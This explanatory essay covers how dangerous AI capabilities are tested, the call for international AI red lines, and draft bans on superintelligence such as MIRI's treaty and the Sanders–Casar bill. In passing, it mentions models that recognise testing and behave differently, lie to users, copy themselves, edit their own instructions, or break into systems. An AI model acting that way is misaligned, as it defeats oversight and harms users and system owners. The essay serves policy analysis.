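The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous capabilities is to ask it questions. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the full test. A high score shows that a model has potentially dangerous knowledge, but not that a novice could use its answers.

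In agent tasks, testers give a model tools and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. These tests work well for cyberattacks and programming because a computer can check the result. They are less useful for biological weapons, where success depends partly on skilled work with real materials.

Companies also ask specialists to question a model at length and grade its advice. These sessions can reveal poor judgement that a multiple-choice test would miss, though the grades depend on the specialist. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic based its conclusion about novel weapons mostly on the model's failures in such sessions. The model had not shown the strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance that the company expected of a rare expert.

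The most direct method is a controlled study of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with access to AI models or with only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represented some of the work of producing a virus.

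About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not by a statistically significant margin. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

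The study is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because the range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling of success. Only nine people in the two groups finished the main sequence, too few to reveal a moderate effect. The setting also matters, since writing a good plan is evidently easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. In a small trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

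Uplift studies are probably the best measure of the harm that the thresholds refer to, but they are slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, companies had released newer models. If a regulator required such a study before every release, each model would be delayed by months, which might be reasonable for the most dangerous models.

### Why a failed test proves little

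One success shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures do not show that it can't. Suppose that a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail all 100 with a probability of 0.97^100, or about 5%. The testers therefore can't confidently exclude a rate of 3%. An attacker who could make another 100 attempts would, at that rate, have about a 95% chance of at least one success. (This matters most for tasks such as hacking, where the attacker can tell which attempt worked.)

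Larger samples would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the particular model, instructions and tools in the test. A model often does better if the tester prompts it to reason step by step or takes the best of several answers. In a 2024 review of its first year of testing, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked even these basic techniques, though it thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated its models.

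Tools can change the result more. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations may do them correctly once it can run a program, and a model that forgets its earlier work can keep notes in a file. Further training can add a skill or stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with enough skill and computing power can make such changes. A model released below a threshold could then cross it a year later, when its developer can no longer withdraw it.

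Some models can also recognise when people are testing them and may behave differently, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

Tests can also become too easy to be informative. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a test of running influence campaigns to suggest that it had reached an Anthropic threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and the model seemed to have reached the limit of what the test could measure. Both are good reasons for doubt, but OpenAI had treated an unresolved result for Astra as a reason to act as though it had crossed the relevant threshold.

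Developers find it harder to rule out dangerous abilities as their models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like". The exact wording of a threshold becomes important only when a model is close to it, which is also when tests are least conclusive.

### The call for international red lines

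In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. The organisers included the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit.

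The call did not specify the red lines, but its organisers suggested examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on systems that copy themselves without authorisation, and on systems that pass themselves off as human. Leaving the choice open made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but postponed the hardest part of the drafting. With less than a month of 2026 left, a general agreement does not appear close.

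The suggested lines would require different kinds of enforcement. An inspector could sample a chatbot's conversations to see whether it claims to be human. Checking that no government has connected AI to its nuclear launch system would require access to some of the world's most secret equipment. A ban on systems able to copy themselves would require the kind of capability tests that companies already struggle to interpret, plus a rule for inconclusive results.

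Anthropic (2026) recommends that legislators start with thresholds based on training computation and spending, but says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. OpenAI has called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass.

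### Ability, behaviour and use

A ban on AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers without permission would prohibit an ability, so it would apply even to a system that had never tried to copy itself. The best reason to prefer this kind of ban is that it applies before any harm occurs and does not depend on the good intentions of whoever controls the system. A developer's promise not to misuse a model gives no protection if a thief steals the model or the developer loses control of it.

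Dangerous abilities are hard to prohibit because they are often combinations of useful ones. A model that can rent a server, transfer files and install software has most of the skills needed to copy itself, and customers pay for those skills. A strict ban on models that can copy themselves might outlaw every good programming agent. Drafters could narrow the ban to models that can also get past ordinary security controls, but inspectors would then have to decide which controls count as ordinary.

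A ban on systems that lead users to believe they are talking to a person prohibits a behaviour. The system may keep the ability to imitate a person, which a novelist might want for dialogue, as long as it does not deceive its users. Developers can train a model to behave differently without making it less capable, and inspectors can look for breaches in tests and records. This kind of ban suits conduct that is common enough to observe. A chatbot that lied about being human once in every million conversations would pass almost any inspection, yet still deceive a thousand people in a billion conversations. That rate might be tolerable for impersonation, but not for a behaviour that could kill thousands of people the first time it occurred.

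A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is a ban on a use. It binds governments regardless of what software they own, and they can still use the same software for weather forecasting or logistics. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need to define AI precisely or agree on how to test it. A use ban is the most natural choice when only a few identifiable people could commit the forbidden act and the technology has many legitimate uses.

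Banning the use of AI to make biological weapons would add little by itself, because making them is already a crime in many countries and someone planning mass murder is unlikely to obey another law. A new rule could instead influence developers, who decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. A ban on releasing a model whose users can get serious help with such weapons would cover public access to Mythos 5.1 without its filters, but would permit Fable 5.1 as long as its filters worked. If the developer published the model's parameters, users could remove the filters, so the release would have to be judged by what the model can do without them.

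## Draft bans on superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence have to describe a machine that does not exist. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A law needs a more precise definition than a statement does. Two detailed attempts at a legal text are a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026.

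The treaty and the bill both define superintelligence partly by what it could do to humanity. Because that definition is almost impossible to apply, the treaty relies mainly on limits on computation, and the bill relies mainly on a list of dangerous abilities. The treaty's limits would stop companies from training new frontier models but let people keep using the old ones. Today's models already have several of the abilities on the bill's list.

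### The power to destroy humanity

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence in its introduction as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's treaty text instead covers any AI whose abilities are so far beyond human ones that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

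The treaty's definition is better suited to a ban because a system that excelled at engineering and persuasion but was bad at judging wine might still be able to kill everyone, even though it would not be smarter than humans at everything. The definition also reflects the fears of MIRI's researchers, who think that developers are not on track to make very capable systems reliably share human aims, and that a system with other aims could cause human extinction, deliberately or as a side effect.

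But no tester can safely find out whether a system meets this definition. Testers can check whether a model can break into a server or help design a virus, but they would still have to guess whether it could combine such skills into a plan that worked. The answer also depends on conditions outside the model. If governments secured their laboratories and power grids, a system that could have destroyed humanity one year might be unable to the next. The missile defence negotiators of 1997 had a similar problem and used the speed and range of test targets as a substitute measure, as MIRI does with the amount of computation used in training.

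### Limits on training

The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of a model after its main training.

These limits are low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training of some existing models. Llama 3.1 used almost forty times the amount that would be prohibited. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, which are also over the limit. They chose a cautious figure because no one knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low.

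A second limit makes the first one easier to enforce. Nobody could keep a cluster of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. If they averaged 40% of that speed, a secret training run would take this long:

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
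| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training prohibited above this | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training prohibited above this | 5 years |

A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but a prohibited run on it would take years. A developer could shorten the run by connecting many small clusters in different buildings. The treaty counts these as one cluster, wherever they are, because their chips are networked to work together, but inspectors would still have to find them.

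The treaty also prevents developers from reducing their computing total by changing the number format. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision and work faster at lower ones. The treaty counts either the operations a chip performs or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Nvidia's experience with export controls shows why leaving the choice of format open would be unwise.

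Some of the treaty's definitions are very broad. It defines artificial intelligence as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", which covers a chess program and arguably the controls of a lift. This breadth does little harm, because classifying a system as AI triggers no duty by itself. A narrow definition would be riskier. If the treaty covered only neural networks, a company that found another way to build a learning machine would fall outside it, much as lasers fell outside the 1972 list of missile defence components. The definition of a training run is also broad and includes "other search/learning methods" alongside the ones developers use now.

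The draft leaves a few definitions unfinished. It defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, plus hardware that could be effectively repurposed for it. The phrase "designed primarily for" has caused problems in arms control before. According to a note in the text, an annex would have to define the chips more precisely.

### Presuming the aim

Under MIRI's treaty, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that exceeded the limits therefore could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better translation tool. The US Army made a similar argument about its LCMS laser, which it described as a device for disrupting optics.

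The presumption can be unfair to individual developers. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A laboratory that repeated the training without permission would legally count as trying to build superintelligence, although a protein model has little use outside biology. The EU AI Act lets a developer above its computing threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the clause in the treaty draft has no such exception.

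The run would be illegal even without the presumption, so the presumption probably matters mainly for how other countries could respond. Scher and colleagues envisage sanctions against governments that refuse to cooperate, and disruption of their projects if necessary. A government is more likely to accept such measures against an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity than against a run that exceeds a limit on computation. That is also a reason to be careful with the presumption, because an accounting error or a medical project could set off the same crisis as a real attempt at superintelligence.

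The blinding laser protocol, by contrast, requires evidence of what a weapon's designers intended and leaves states free to research, build and store the weapon. Those freedoms matter less for lasers, because a laser in storage hurts nobody. MIRI fears a system that might act without anyone deciding to use it, so a ban that applied only to use would come too late. Its treaty therefore covers "dangerous AI activities", which include steps well before the final one.

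### Old models and new ideas

The treaty would let people continue to use existing models. MIRI's researchers wrote it in 2025, when existing models were considerably weaker than they are now. If governments adopted the same rule today, OpenAI could keep running Astra, even though it is skilled at cyberattacks. Further training of Astra would count as post-training, subject to the 10^23 limit. But the treaty's list of restricted training methods leaves out anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts, so companies might still improve the performance of old models considerably.

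Better algorithms are the larger problem. If the computation needed for a given result falls about sixfold each year, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit one year from now would achieve as much as a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP does today, which is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. Scher and colleagues expect this and would restrict research as well as training. The treaty's description of frontier methods covers model architectures, training algorithms, the selection and generation of data, and methods nobody has invented yet.

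Restrictions on research are much harder to police than restrictions on chips. Advanced chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, but a researcher can work out a better training algorithm on paper. MIRI proposes to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. It says the restrictions would narrowly target work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They seem hard to keep narrow, because a more efficient training method helps weather forecasters as much as it helps people who want superintelligence.

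Governments could change the limits after the treaty took effect. An executive council would run the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changes so that the rules can be updated quickly enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party that objects to a change in the schedules can send it to the conference of all the parties. A two-member council could act faster if both governments agreed, but a disagreement between them would presumably block any change.

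In its paper, MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the American lead in AI and creating some openings for authoritarian governments, and that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI also accepts that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but argues that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous.

### Matching humans or beating them

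Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The definition seems to have changed in between. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

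The difference could matter for a model already on the market. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that can equal humans at most intellectual work. Under "match or exceed", Brockman's statement would have been evidence that Astra was illegal. Under the later wording, OpenAI could reply that the ban does not cover a model that only matches people.

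The test of human performance has other difficulties. "Human" could mean an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on a test in their own field in 2025, and would have beaten an average adult by far more. The number of domains is also a matter of choice. Someone who counts mathematics, programming and law as three domains, and all physical skill as one, will find that AI wins more of them than someone who lists carpentry, nursing and cooking separately. (The word "cognitive" might exclude such work, though nurses would disagree.)

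The bill's other definition, which resembles MIRI's, covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary had added "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", which would cover much less capable systems. A program that ran an effective disinformation campaign might undermine the American government, but few people would call it superintelligent.

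### Precursor traits

The bill also bans AI systems with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the libertarian magazine Reason.

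Current models appear to have all five of these traits on at least one reasonable reading.

| Trait | Evidence from current models | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI | How much acceleration is "great" |
| Hacking into computers | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Whether authorised security testing counts |
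| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic judged that its newest model in September could help people with basic training make a known weapon | Whether filters remove the trait |
| Deceiving humans | Models sometimes lie to users despite their developers' efforts | Whether fiction and games count |
| Modifying its own functions | Programming agents can edit their own instructions and tools | Whether "functions" means more than the model's parameters |

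In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the increase in pace to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, then AI made progress at least 50% faster than the old rate. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a great acceleration. However, the bill also covers a system that can "automate" AI research, and it sets no minimum for how much of the research the system must automate.

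Deception may be the hardest trait to define. A model that can write convincing dialogue for a swindler has the ability to deceive, and so does one that can bluff at poker. If the bill covers that ability, it probably outlaws every capable language model. If it covers only models that mislead their users without being told to, developers could try to train the behaviour away.

How the bill treats weapons capabilities depends largely on whether it applies to the underlying model or to the product. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters. Fable might not "display" a prohibited capability to an ordinary user, but Anthropic can switch the filters off, so it would still possess a system that has the capability.

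The bill would forbid developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for internal use. This is broader than most weapons bans in force. It would cover models that a company never releases, which is sensible because some of the most worrying incidents this year involved agents inside companies or in tests. It could also cover a student with a copy of a freely available model on a university computer.

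### Is the bill meant to ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies are developing now. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. He also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

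Schlangen seems to be right about what the bill covers, but his objection to banning abilities is weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention also forbids governments to hold weapons that have not hurt anyone, and a ban on something that might destroy humanity could hardly wait until the harm occurred. A more troubling problem is that the traits are common in useful software, whereas weaponised anthrax has no peaceful use.

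He also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The maximum sentence is 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty". In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. There is a good reason to punish it, because a developer could otherwise protect itself by not testing its models. But the rule is harsh when the law is this vague, because almost every developer knows there is a risk that its model can deceive someone.

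The sponsors may well want the bill to cover current models. They described two of the listed traits in today's models, so the overlap is unlikely to be an accident. Sen. Bernie Sanders told reporters that companies whose leaders admit to losing control should not be free to build more advanced products. According to a summary from his office, the bill's new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that the sponsors expect to find some. If they consider today's models dangerous, the bill's coverage of those models is not a drafting flaw.

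Other parts of the bill fit this reading less well. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. It would immediately halt development of advanced systems, which a summary of the bill defines as those trained on 10^25 operations or more, but only until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies could then apply for a charter to build and sell these systems. A licensing system for the most advanced models would be strange if nearly all of them were permanently illegal because they could write a convincing lie.

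The department could resolve this by chartering models whose developers had removed the listed traits. That might work for some traits, since a developer can filter biology out of the training data. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that ability is largely skill at programming. A narrower list, perhaps one that counted a trait only if the model showed it without human direction, would leave some models for the department to charter.

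The condition for ending the pause is also odd. The bill's pause ends once officials have been hired and rules written, whereas the public statement of 2025 wanted a prohibition to last until scientists agreed that development was safe. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it through quick hiring and undemanding rules.

### One country or many

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

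Some people who want strict regulation still think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called for an AI agency in his 2023 Senate testimony. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

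MIRI's own analysis supports the objection to acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China agreement not enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. The bill tells the new department to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them. President Trump, whose signature the bill would normally need, told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

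Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks a ban. A British law would presumably apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but neither country could stop DeepSeek by legislation.

### A narrower ban on self-improvement

The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance of passing in the Congress where it was introduced, which ends in January 2027. In November Casar turned to a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate about Anthropic. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" on RSI in the next Congress, which he hoped might attract some Republicans.

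Casar has not yet said in detail what the bill would prohibit. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) appears there only once and is not defined. The closest the September bill comes to a definition is its first precursor trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. This trait does not require recursion, so a program that helped engineers find errors twice as fast might qualify even if it never contributed to its own successor. Casar also said in the interview that the country "cannot just allow RSI to go unabated", which sounds more like a limit than a ban.

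The cap that California recommended the same month would apply to the activity of a model designing its own successor without human input. A company could therefore keep a model that was good at AI research as long as people took part in the work. An inspector could look at who chose the experiments and who started the training runs.

It is hard to decide how much human input is enough. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 changes to the next model every day and an engineer approves each one after a glance. The engineer has contributed about as much as the officer who approves 200 targets in an hour, and the company is outside California's definition. If the law required the engineer to understand every change, it would restrain companies much more, but an inspector would have to judge what the engineer understood.

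A third possibility is to regulate the pace of progress, which is what people fear most about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic tried this in its own policy and had to revise the wording twice within months. Pace is also a property of a company or an industry rather than a model, and several companies may contribute to it. If the pace doubled because five laboratories had each adopted better AI tools, a law would have to specify which of them had broken it.
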